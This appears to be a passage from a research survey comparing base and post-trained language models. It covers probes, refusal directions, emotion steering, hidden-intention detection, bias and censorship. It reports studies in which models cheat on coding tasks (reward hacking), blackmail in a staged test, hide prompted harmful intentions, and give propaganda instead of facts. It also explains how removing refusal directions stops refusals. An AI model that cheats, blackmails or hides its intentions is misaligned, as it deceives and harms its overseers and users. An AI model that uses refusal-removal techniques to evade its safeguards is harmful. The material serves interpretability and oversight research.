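| Inherited, then silenced | encodes it and sometimes expresses it | encodes it but rarely expresses it |
| Added | doesn't encode it | encodes it but rarely expresses it |
| Erased | encodes it | doesn't encode it |

Erased content leaves no expression gap, because the network no longer represents it. Someone reading only the Assistant's replies could not tell the rows apart, because the replies omit the content in all of them.

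### How the comparison works

Researchers give a model and its base version the same text, save the activations at the same layer and token, and train a probe on each model's activations to detect a property. If both probes succeed on new examples, both models encode the property. Both probes can use clues in the vocabulary, so those clues are less likely to explain a difference between the two scores than to explain a high score on one model.

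To test whether the base and post-trained models encode a property in the same way, researchers apply the probe trained on one model to the other without retraining it. Training a separate probe on each model isn't enough, because both probes can succeed even if the encodings differ. Transferring a probe can work because post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the two networks have the same layers and often use similar directions. If the base model's probe fails on the post-trained model but a newly trained probe works there, post-training has changed how the network encodes the property without removing it. Researchers can also transfer steering directions and patched activations, either from the base model to the post-trained model (forward) or the reverse (backward).

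Checkpoints, copies of a model saved between training stages, can show when a change happened. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a clean baseline with three successive versions of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The first had trained on invented documents describing such cheats, the second had also gone through reinforcement learning on coding, and the third had then received safety training. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the researchers made the reply start with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the J-lens's top ten. The baseline had almost none, but the words were already common after training on the documents alone. The coding stage strengthened them, and safety training weakened them without removing them.

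The main practical difficulty is the chat format. Chat models process conversations in a template where special tokens mark whose turn it is, and these tokens may be rare or absent in the base model's training data. Researchers often record activations at these tokens, just before the reply begins, so if a probe fails there on the base model, the cause may be the unfamiliar tokens.

One solution is to write the conversation as plain text. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) starts the text with a line explaining that dialogues between people and an AI assistant follow, then labels the turns "User" and "Assistant". Another solution is to show both models worked examples of the task. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) placed two true and two false statements, with answers, before each test statement so that both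 models would answer TRUE or FALSE.

These formats are less natural for the post-trained model, so it may behave somewhat differently than in a normal chat. Running the post-trained model in both its own template and the plain format would be a useful check. If its readings differ between formats about as much as they differ from the base model's, format alone could explain the result.

Base models may also have learned about AI assistants already. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 how it felt about Anthropic retiring it. It replied that it was an AI assistant created by Anthropic to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", a phrase from the AI industry. Content found in a base model may therefore still be related to assistants.

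### Truth carries over better than refusal

Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of several open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first looked at where the models store facts. They ran a model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false version with Seattle in place of Paris. Then they copied one activation at a time from the true run into the false run and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. The positions with the most effect on the answer were almost the same before and after post-training. On seven datasets, the maps of these effects for Llama's base and Instruct versions had correlations of 0.98 or higher.

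Du and colleagues also copied activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and also develops new ones.

Post-training barely changed the direction for truth. The direction was computed by difference of means on five datasets and tested on a sixth. On the Instruct model, the base model's probe was always within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of the Instruct model's own probe, and it was more accurate on three of the six datasets. On statements about cities, the base probe scored 95.9% on the Instruct model but only 81.1% on the base model, so post-training had apparently made truth easier to read for those statements. The base direction was also about as good as the Instruct model's own at flipping the Instruct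 model's answers.

These were simple statements about topics such as translations and chemical symbols, so the result may not extend to a judgement that a document is forged. For simple facts, though, the result supports the idea that the base model's knowledge survives post-training even when the Assistant doesn't state it.

Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They removed it while the model responded to new harmful requests, and added it while the model responded to harmless ones. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused. The "dialogue-trained" model started from the same base model and was trained further only on example dialogues.

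| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Dialogue-trained model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base direction hardly affects the Instruct model, but this may partly be because it was a poor direction to begin with. Removing it from the base model only lowered refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 17%. Removing it from the dialogue-trained model didn't reduce refusals of harmful requests, yet the direction made that model refuse 85% of harmless ones, so it can evidently trigger refusal in a model that doesn't rely on it.

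Connor Kissane and colleagues had earlier found that a refusal direction taken from an instruct model also works in its base model. The base model can therefore respond to this direction even if it seldom produces it unprompted.

Researchers who use one probe on both models need to first check that it transfers for the content they are studying. If they used the base model's refusal direction on Llama Instruct, they could wrongly conclude that post-training had removed the concept.

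### Reactions that post-training adds

The J-lens comparisons of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model suggest that some unspoken content comes from post-training. With the 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg Tylenol prompts, only the post-trained model's readout contained a safety judgement while the model was still processing the user's message. The researchers suggest that a post-trained model can use its activations on the user's words to prepare the Assistant's reaction because it only has to write the Assistant's turns, whereas a base model has to predict the user's next word.

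They tested this idea on nine prompts in which a user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical help, such as preserving a late relative's letters. During the reply, words such as "sorry" and "grief" reached the top of the J-lens list in both models, and both offered similar condolences. During the user's message, these words tended to rank higher in the post-trained model than in the base model. The base model can produce the same sympathy, but it seems to represent it in this form only once the Assistant's turn begins.

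While it reads the message, the base model may still encode the danger of 8,000 mg in a form the J-lens can't detect. Training a probe for dangerous doses on the base model's activations would help show whether post-training added the judgement or only made it verbalizable.

The unspoken "BUT" has better controls. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 choose against its preferences, for example between better animal welfare and cheaper food, the word was much stronger than in the base model given the same forced choice. It was also much weaker in three control conditions, where the forced answer was one of the following:

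- the option the model prefers
- an implausible choice for someone else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner wanting dearer food
- a factual error, such as the wrong capital city

Words such as "although" and "despite" appeared in both models after factual errors and implausible choices, so the base model already represents some kinds of conflict. Post-training seems to add a specific reaction to violations of the Assistant's own preferences.

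When the model was forced to give a factual error or an implausible choice for someone else, it defended the answer only 3% of the time and almost always corrected itself or stopped. By comparison, it defended dispreferred options 88% of the time. The model can therefore object to words it has been made to say. Perhaps it rarely does so for preferences because neither option is wrong, so arguing for the stated one is a reasonable way to continue.

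Role-play produced a similar difference. When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 other characters, such as a demon or a poet, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the lens output at the start of its turn. They didn't when it spoke as Claude, and they never ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. The word "disclaimer" appeared in none of the transcripts, so the lens output was not a copy of the text.

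In another experiment, the researchers told both models to copy a sentence while not thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied it perfectly, but the forbidden concept still reached the J-lens's top five in nearly every trial. The lens also showed words beginning with "fail" in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and 17% of the base model's, and "damn" in 82% and 30%, respectively. It showed none of these words for either model when the researchers told the models to think about the concept.

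Both models wrote only the required sentence, so the expression rate for these failure words is zero in both. If a failure word counts as detected when it ranks in the lens's top five, post-training widened the expression gap from 17 to 93 percentage points, entirely because the lens detected these words more often. The increase therefore can't come from the Assistant withholding something the base model said.

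The researchers tentatively interpret the words as a sign that the model monitors its own thinking, but the words may just be a reaction to the instruction. The models almost never managed to suppress the concept, so there were few successful trials in which to check whether the words disappeared.

### Emotions before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the same two models using emotion directions instead of the J-lens. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Sonnet 4.5 write stories about a character who feels that emotion. To get each direction, they averaged the activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They measured these directions in both models at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

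Post-training preserved much of the pattern of emotion readings. The base and post-trained models' readings had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult or emotionally charged ones. Post-training raised the readings for "brooding", "gloomy" and "vulnerable" and lowered those for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". These changes were very similar on both sets of prompts, with a correlation of 0.90, so post-training seems to have shifted the Assistant's general tone.

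This shift doesn't necessarily widen the expression gap, because the replies changed too. When asked about being retired, the base model wrote that it had no personal fears about its existence, while the post-trained model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". After extravagant praise, the post-trained model wrote that it felt a bit uncomfortable. The shift was larger in later layers, which is consistent with these activations reflecting the tone of the reply the model is about to write.

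Sofroniew and colleagues assume that each direction means the same thing in both models. The similar patterns and the stability of the truth direction support this assumption, but refusal shows that it can fail. Recomputing the emotion directions from the base model's activations would test the assumption directly.

They also looked for emotions that a speaker has but doesn't show. They generated dialogues in which, for example, Cameron is desperate after losing a promotion but talks calmly to a colleague. From these they computed a new set of directions for the hidden emotions. The directions respond to lines such as "I am not angry" from someone with good reason to be. Adding the fear direction made a character whose life was under threat reply, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man."

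When users insult Claude, the new anger direction is active during its calm reply and the ordinary anger direction is not. Sofroniew and colleagues call the new directions *emotion deflection* directions because they seem to represent the act of not showing an emotion, rather than an emotion the Assistant is hiding. In a staged blackmail test, strengthening them had little or no effect on the blackmail rate, while strengthening the ordinary desperation direction raised it from 22% to 72% in one scenario.

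A search for a lasting hidden emotion also failed. In the generated dialogues, a probe correctly identified which of 15 emotions a speaker was hiding 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. The researchers ran these tests only on the post-trained model, so the results don't show whether emotion deflection comes from pre-training.

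An ordinary emotion direction can still affect behaviour without showing in the text. On coding tasks with impossible requirements, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the desperation direction and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. In one example, it cheated with no visible sign of desperation in its writing. Because the researchers added the desperation themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often the direction affects behaviour unnoticed in normal use.

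### Hidden intentions that a base model can detect

A base model can also help researchers interpret what a post-trained model writes. In a system prompt the reader never sees, Amram told Olmo 3 7B Instruct that it secretly wanted to harm the user, but had no opportunity to do so and should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday moral questions, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed answers that contained revealing words, that a judge model found harmful, or that the judge could distinguish from an ordinary assistant's.

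The base model then scored each remaining answer *x* to a question *q* under two descriptions of the assistant. Description *A* said that it secretly wanted to harm the user, and description *B* said only that it reads and answers messages. The score is

Λ(*x*) = log P(*x* | *A*, *q*) − log P(*x* | *B*, *q*)

A positive score means that the answer is more likely if the assistant has the secret wish. A single answer provides little evidence, so Amram added the scores of 30 answers. These totals separated the secretly harmful model's answers from those of a model without the prompt, with an AUC of 0.94. When asked directly which prompt had produced the answers, GPT-4.1 reached an AUC of 0.48, and the model that wrote them reached 0.36. A badly set threshold can't explain these low figures, because the AUC doesn't depend on one.

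Amram takes this as evidence that the model contains information the Assistant persona is not aware of. The result is weaker evidence about base models in particular, because the post-trained model separated the answers even better than the base model did when Amram gave it the real system prompts and used its probabilities in the same way. The main contrast is therefore between a model's probabilities and its stated verdict. Both are external measurements in the terms of *Inside-Out*, so the study doesn't show what the activations encode.

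The base model had a clearer advantage when the answers came from a different family of models. On Olmo's answers, the base version of Qwen2.5 reached 0.82, while Qwen2.5 Instruct reached only 0.61 even with the exact hidden prompts. Amram speculates that base models from different developers resemble one another because they learn from similar text, and that post-training then makes them less alike.

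It is less clear what the base model detects. A description that mentioned only some "hidden intention" identified the secretly harmful answers just as well, with an AUC of 0.95. But it also perfectly separated answers from a model told to love owls, which had no hidden intention. The base model was probably detecting that the other model had been given special instructions. Specific descriptions reveal more, distinguishing a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.64 for the best prompted classifier. Given six possible prompts, the base model picked the right one 56% of the time after 30 answers, while the classifiers did no better than chance.

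Auditors would need to supply the candidate intentions themselves. In the six-way test, Amram had to leave out the description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model favoured it for any text from a post-trained model. The models were also small, and their intentions came from a prompt. Intentions acquired in training might leave different traces.

### When post-training weakens a representation

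In research on racial bias, post-training widened a gap in one case and seems to have weakened the representation itself in another. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared what twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, predicted about writers of African American English and Standardized American English. In one example, the first writer says that bad dreams "be feelin too real" and the second that they "feel too real". The prompts did not mention race.

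The models associated the African American dialect with words such as "lazy" and "ignorant". Overall, these associations were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that researchers had recorded in people since 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often in hypothetical murder trials. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked about African Americans directly, their strongest associations were all positive.

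Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback widened the gap by hiding the prejudice only on the surface. They worked from output probabilities, so their study shows that the prejudice affects the models' judgements but does not show how the networks encode it. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, so the findings may not apply to current ones.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of Llama 3 models. Their explicit prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a stereotyped association, such as "black" with "revolver". Their implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". The table shows how often the 70B models gave the response biased against "black".

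| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score close to 0% on the explicit prompts and about 50% on the implicit ones. Post-training therefore reduced one kind of bias and increased the other.

Sun and colleagues propose that the post-trained model may read the ambiguous words "black" and "white" as colours, so the caution it has learned about race isn't triggered. The model's implicit score fell to 38.5% when they replaced these words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, but stayed high, at 93.6%, when they made clear that the words were colours.

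To test this, they copied activations from the implicit prompts into a question that asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. The score is how much this raised the probability of "color" minus how much it raised the probability of "race", so a positive score means a shift toward colour and a negative score means a shift toward race. These are the results for the 8B models.

| Words in the implicit prompt | Base | Post-trained |
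|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous "black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| Explicit colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The post-trained model treats the ambiguous words almost exactly like explicit colours. Post-training seems to have weakened the link from these words to race. It didn't erase the concept of race, since the model still connects names with race.

The base model's scores are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues take scores near zero to mean that the base model represents both meanings. But the score was also near zero for names, which don't refer to colours. The base model may simply be bad at answering this kind of multiple-choice question, which would be another instance of the format problem. A second method, in which each model described its own activations in words, gives the claim some independent support. The post-trained model mentioned race 74.4% less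 often than the base model.

The interventions on the post-trained 8B model are more convincing. Copying activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the model reduced its implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning it on 431 examples that treated the ambiguous words as racial reduced the figure to about 42%, and changing only the first 20 of its 32 layers worked just as well. However, the 8B model also gave biased responses to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it lacked the 70B model's contrast between explicit answers and word pairings.

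In a case like this, a search for unspoken thoughts about race could find very little, so the measured gap between what the model represents and what its persona says would be small. The bias would remain, partly because the model did not represent race as possibly relevant.

### Searching for differences with crosscoders

All of these comparisons require researchers to choose a concept or a list of words in advance. A *crosscoder* looks for differences without that choice. Researchers run both models on the same text and train one set of features to reconstruct both models' activations, with only a few features active for each token:

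*h*_base ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ(base) and *h*_post ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ(post)

Here *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* on that token, which is the same for both models, and *d*ᵢ is its direction, which can differ. After training, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions:

*R*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ(post)‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ(base)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(post)‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature, a value near 1 that only the post-trained model has it, and a value near 0 that only the base model does. To work out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages where it is most active.

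Training can make a shared feature look new. The usual training objective keeps few features active by penalising each feature's strength multiplied by the lengths of its directions. If the base model represents a concept only weakly, shortening the base model's direction to zero may reduce the penalty more than it increases the error. Researchers should therefore test an apparently new feature on the base model's activations, for example with a probe. They should also check whether the feature is active mainly on chat markers, because such a feature may reflect only the format of the conversation.

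## Telling withheld content from missing content

When the Assistant declines to answer a question, the user can't tell from the refusal whether the network holds the answer. Researchers can test this by weakening whatever causes the refusal and checking the new answer. If it matches an independent record, such as a survey or a historical fact, the network probably already held the answer. If it is made up, the content may have been missing, or the intervention may have damaged it. The method is therefore better at showing that content is present than that it is absent.

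### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues recount in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers compute this direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on requests it should decline and on harmless ones. In Du and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, removing the direction almost eliminated refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

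Adding the refusal direction creates a fairly clear case of withheld content. If a model explains how to bake bread, then declines once researchers add the direction, it presumably still has the recipe. Removing the direction is harder to interpret, because removing random directions might reduce refusals just as much, and the new answers may not be true.

### Cultural knowledge behind a refusal

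Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for withheld answers on a subject where answers can be checked against surveys. They asked 26 models how people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa would answer 864 questions from two opinion surveys. Twenty-nine of the questions dealt with sensitive topics that safety training often targets, such as gender roles and religious tolerance.

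Each answer is a number on a scale, so the researchers could read the model's scores for the possible numbers even when it went on to refuse. From these scores they computed an expected answer *ŷ* and compared it with the average human answer *y*:

accuracy = 1 − |*ŷ* − *y*| / (length of the scale)

On the sensitive questions, the expected answers behind refusals had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave. Zahraei and colleagues call this the *alignment veto*, meaning that the model has an accurate answer but refuses to give it.

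Comparing refusals and answers to the same question reduces the difference to only 0.025, less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Reversing the answer labels moved one model's score on a single question by 0.147 on average, so the measure is only useful for averages over many questions. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the average advantage disappeared, although the refused distributions still resembled the human ones more closely than the given answers did. The refused distributions also carried only weak information about the particular country, so the models may mostly have been withholding a rough idea of opinion in the region.

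Mislabelled refusals don't seem to explain the result. People read 500 replies that an automated judge had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27% of them. Excluding replies that were probably mislabelled raised the advantage on the 29 questions from 0.025 to 0.030.

The study also separates withheld answers from missing ones. Models often refused 11 of the 29 questions but were fairly accurate when they did answer. They readily answered nine others, mostly about gender equality, and got them wrong, so no better answer was being withheld. But the boundary isn't always clear. Zahraei and colleagues give LGBTQ+ questions as an example of withholding, yet models' average accuracy when they answered these was 0.58, the same as for gender equality.

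Models sometimes answered a question they had refused once it was reworded. One version of OLMo 3 7B refused, when playing a Jordanian, to rate the statement that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. Asked how an average Jordanian would respond, it gave 3 out of 4, which matches the survey average. Across all the models, this change of wording reduced refusals of sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6%. After the change, the expected answers for the questions models still refused were less accurate than the answers they gave. Zahraei and colleagues had predicted this because they expected the rewording to elicit the accurate answers first.

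They also intervened on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 20 test items. Adding the refusal direction raised the refusal rate from 15% to 100%, and weakening the direction lowered the rate to zero. They report that the model then gave the answer its scores had already favoured. But the unmodified model had refused only three items, so this tested very few withheld answers. In a Tülu 3 model, removing the refusal direction at one layer eliminated every refusal, but removing random directions at that layer eliminated 88% of them. In Llama, the refusal direction did no better than random ones at any layer.

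The contrast was sharper in a patching experiment, which used 48 pairs of countries for which the same Tülu model answered a question about one country and refused it about the other. Copying activations from the answered case into the refused one turned the refusal into an answer in 42 pairs, while copying in the opposite direction turned the answer into a refusal in only 7.

This is good evidence that the copied activations affect whether the model answers, although the pairs cover only eight questions. It is weaker evidence about what the model had withheld, because the activations came from a question about a different country and may also encode that country's answer. Comparing the new answers with survey data for the country the model had refused to answer about would help settle this. The asymmetry is also puzzling if the activations contain a simple switch between answering and refusing,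 which should work about equally well in both directions.

Zahraei and colleagues trace the veto to preference training, the stage that rewards preferred answers over rejected ones. The table shows how OLMo 3 32B handled the sensitive questions after each stage.

| Training so far | Refused | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Example dialogues | 9.3% | 0.599 |
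| Preferences | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals doubled during preference training and nearly doubled again in the final stage, while the accuracy of the answers didn't fall. This fits the idea that training added refusals without erasing knowledge.

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which is like a crosscoder for a single model, and found a feature in Tülu 3 8B that was active on 28.6% of sensitive items and none of the benign ones. Switching the feature off changed the answers read from the model's activations by about the same amount after preference training as in the finished model. They compared only these two stages, so the feature may already have existed before preference training. It was close to noise in OLMo and Llama.

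### Recognising a topic and acting on it

A model can withhold facts by giving an approved account instead of refusing. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied this using topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Tibet. Frank matched 24 prompts on these topics with 24 controls and trained probes on nine open models to tell the two sets of prompts apart.

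Every probe scored 100% on its training prompts, but so did probes for food versus technology and probes with randomly shuffled labels. With 48 examples and thousands of numbers per activation, a linear probe can separate almost any two groups. So Frank trained probes on five of the six topics and tested them on the sixth. At each model's best layer, they were right 94% to 100% of the time, while probes with shuffled labels scored about 50% in a similar test. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the scores somewhat, and for one model the average over the middle layers was only 79%. Still, the models seem to represent political sensitivity in a form that carries over to new topics.

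The four models behaved very differently. Human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language responses from each and could place a response in more than one category.

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Frank concludes that recognising a topic and acting on it are separate, and calls the learned link between them *routing*. Yi-1.5-9B is an example of recognition without routing, because its activations distinguish the sensitive prompts but it never refused one in English. Frank inferred routing from behaviour and interventions, without locating a part of the network that carries it out.

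GLM-Z1 provides simpler evidence of withheld content. It gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English, but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong when asked in Chinese. The network evidently holds the facts. Trouble recalling them in Chinese is a poor explanation for the refusals, though it might explain vague answers.

Frank then removed the direction for political sensitivity from four models and reports that in three of them this removed the censorship and produced accurate answers. But of 32 responses from these three models, only 17 were accurate afterward, up from 15. Partly factual responses rose from 5 to 7, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. Removing sentiment, formality or random directions instead had little effect on refusals. But the three models had refused only between two and five of 48 prompts beforehand, so there was little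 room for any intervention to make a difference.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but gave false historical accounts. It substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign. Of 96 responses, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and 1% were accurate. Frank's explanation is that in this model the direction also carries facts about the topic, so removing the direction removes those facts too. Another possible cause is that Frank subtracted more than the activation's whole component along the direction, which reverses the signal instead of just removing it. In either case, someone who saw only the false answers could wrongly conclude that the model had never learned the facts.

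Refusal counts can miss withholding. On the sensitive prompts in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused 25% of the time and the later Qwen3.5-4B never refused, but an automated judge gave the later model's answers the maximum score for following the Chinese government's narrative. The exact scores are doubtful, because the same judge labelled 43 responses evasive in a related task and a human rater agreed on only 14. The change from refusing to answering is clearer, though it rests on only 16 prompts.

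Safety refusals may involve a similar separation. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions. A model could therefore judge a request harmful and still answer it without mentioning that judgement. Requests that a model should decline usually differ from harmless ones in both harmfulness and refusal, so the difference of means between them may mix the judgement of harm with the decision to decline. Removing this refusal direction could then weaken the judgement that researchers want the Assistant to reveal.

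### Planted thoughts and false confessions

Researchers usually have no survey or historical record against which to check a model's answers about itself. Planting a thought solves this problem, because they know what they planted. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added the direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations. They told the model this would happen on half of the trials and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The table shows how often Gemma 3 27B answered yes.

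| Version | Thought planted | Nothing planted |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Post-trained model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Post-trained model, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The post-trained model almost always denied having an injected thought, but its rare reports were reliable. Removing the refusal direction made it report injected thoughts about six times as often. The researchers suggest that refusal training suppresses true reports by teaching models to deny having thoughts or internal states. Four other models showed gains at some settings, though OLMo's average gain was negligible. Removing a random direction usually didn't help.

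The base model can't distinguish trials with something to report from trials with nothing to report. It says yes about 40% of the time in both, so removing refusal does not merely uncover a more candid base model. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to tell the trials apart appeared only after preference training, not after training on example dialogues. Zahraei and colleagues link preference training to extra refusals, but it also seems to make true reports possible.

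The researchers traced these reports to features that normally push the model towards answering "No". A planted concept activates other features, earlier in the network, that suppress this default. The mechanism is much weaker in the base model, and it still works when the researchers remove the refusal direction. Removing that direction must therefore increase the reports in some other way, perhaps by letting the model use evidence that it normally doesn't.

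The 7.3% of false reports is a serious problem if true cases are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100 contained something to report. The model would confess in 63.8% of those conversations and in 7.3% of the other 99, so the share of its confessions that were true would be

(0.01 × 0.638) / (0.01 × 0.638 + 0.99 × 0.073) ≈ 8%

In the experiment, where half the trials contained a planted thought, the corresponding figure is about 90%. The reports are also less reliable about which concept was planted than about whether one was. With refusal removed, the model reported a thought and named the right concept in 24.1% of trials with a planted thought, so most of its reports gave the wrong concept or none.

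Removing refusal can therefore produce false confessions as well as true ones, and so can changing a model's style. When the researchers trained models to write more emotionally, the models reported more of the planted thoughts but also many more that hadn't been planted. Training them to affirm that they have internal states, by contrast, generally increased true reports and kept false ones near zero. A model can thus become more forthcoming without becoming less accurate, but researchers can only confirm this if they include trials in which no thought was planted.

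A model can also confess falsely by claiming text that someone else wrote. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, report that removing the refusal direction largely stopped models from distinguishing their own answers from text that researchers had written into their responses. Removing random directions often weakened this ability too, so the ability does not depend on refusal alone.

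Steering a model towards a confession raises a related problem. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) criticises an experiment in which researchers built a direction from the difference between answers that claimed consciousness and answers that denied it. Adding the direction made models claim consciousness more often. This shows that the claim depends on the model's tendency to make such claims, but not that it depends on any state the claim describes.

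A model may also deny something because it has no relevant knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Across nine evaluations and 12 models, the predictions correlated at only 0.04 with actual behaviour. The correlation rose only to 0.24 when a model saw the exact test questions. The same model's predictions about capable AI agents in general correlated better with its behaviour (0.28), as did other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). The models seem to have a rough theory of how AI systems behave, but little knowledge of themselves.

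The low correlations could still reflect withholding, since models often claimed they would almost never misbehave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore used a list experiment, a survey technique in which respondents say only how many statements on a list are true of them, so they can admit to one without revealing which. The method failed wherever direct questions had failed, so most of the self-knowledge was probably missing rather than withheld.

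*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a case that is hard to classify as either withheld or missing content. Researchers planted a pain state in a model, where it changed the model's behaviour and remained readable at the point where the answer forms. With training, the model could name the state without error. Without that training, its reports never exceeded those of matched controls by more than 2.2 percentage points across the many ways of asking that the researchers tried. The content is therefore encoded and used, but the network may lack a working connection between the state and its reports until training builds one, in which case there may be no refusal to remove.

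### More than one refusal direction

All of these tests are harder to interpret if several mechanisms can make a model decline. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models. The kinds included refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks that the model can't carry out, and questions that assume it has a body or human experiences. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

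When the researchers added any of these directions, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused. One direction produced warnings about harm, while another made the model emphasise that it was not human. This helps explain why a single direction had seemed sufficient.

Removing the directions gave different results. On a mixed set of prompts, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal eliminated at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, whereas removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds eliminated 81%. Results for individual directions varied more in the other two models, but removing the combined direction again eliminated the most refusals. The different kinds of refusal therefore appear to share a component that most of the individual directions capture poorly.

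If researchers remove one refusal direction and the Assistant still doesn't give the content, they can't conclude that the network lacks it, because another kind of refusal may be blocking it. Removing all kinds at once creates the opposite problem, because some refusals are honest. For example, the Assistant is being honest when it says it can't describe its childhood, because it never had one. If it can no longer decline the question, it may invent an answer, which a careless researcher could count as released content.

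Counting refusals can also make a model appear to release withheld content when it hasn't. Khindkar and Povarova compared a direction for harmful requests with one for questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. The two were about 75 degrees apart in Gemma 2 9B. When the researchers switched off features associated with the second direction, refusals of questions about the model fell from 100% to 35%, according to a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. But a language model's ratings of how far the replies complied showed no statistically significant change. Many of the formal refusals had become deflections. The experiment used at most 20 prompts of each kind, so it could have missed a small real change.

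The same study casts doubt on the reasons models give for refusing. When Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-request direction while Gemma answered questions about itself, the model still refused most of them but began to talk about harm. Safety terms such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while adding random directions produced no such rise. A model can thus give a different reason for refusing without changing its decision to refuse. Whether it says "I can't share that" or "I don't have that information" may depend only on which style of refusal is active, so the wording is poor evidence of whether the model represents the content.

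## Changing the persona to see what comes out

Apart from refusing, the Assistant may also leave something out because a character like that wouldn't say it. Researchers can test for this by changing the character and keeping the question the same. If the content then appears, the Assistant may have left it out because of its character rather than because the network didn't represent it.

Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the square root of 27. The model normally answers 3√3, but when the system prompt gave it the persona of a preschool student, it replied, "I don't know! That sounds like a big math problem for grown-ups." Internal features for a child speaking and for role-playing as a child strengthened this response. With the same persona, the model did answer when asked for the square root of 25, but it became more likely to decline when Kauvar strengthened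 a feature for problems that can't easily be solved.

The network can work out the root of 27, and the character determines whether it gives the answer. This case is clear because anyone can check the answer. Opinions and suspicions are harder to interpret, because a new character may have different ones.

### How researchers compute the Assistant Axis

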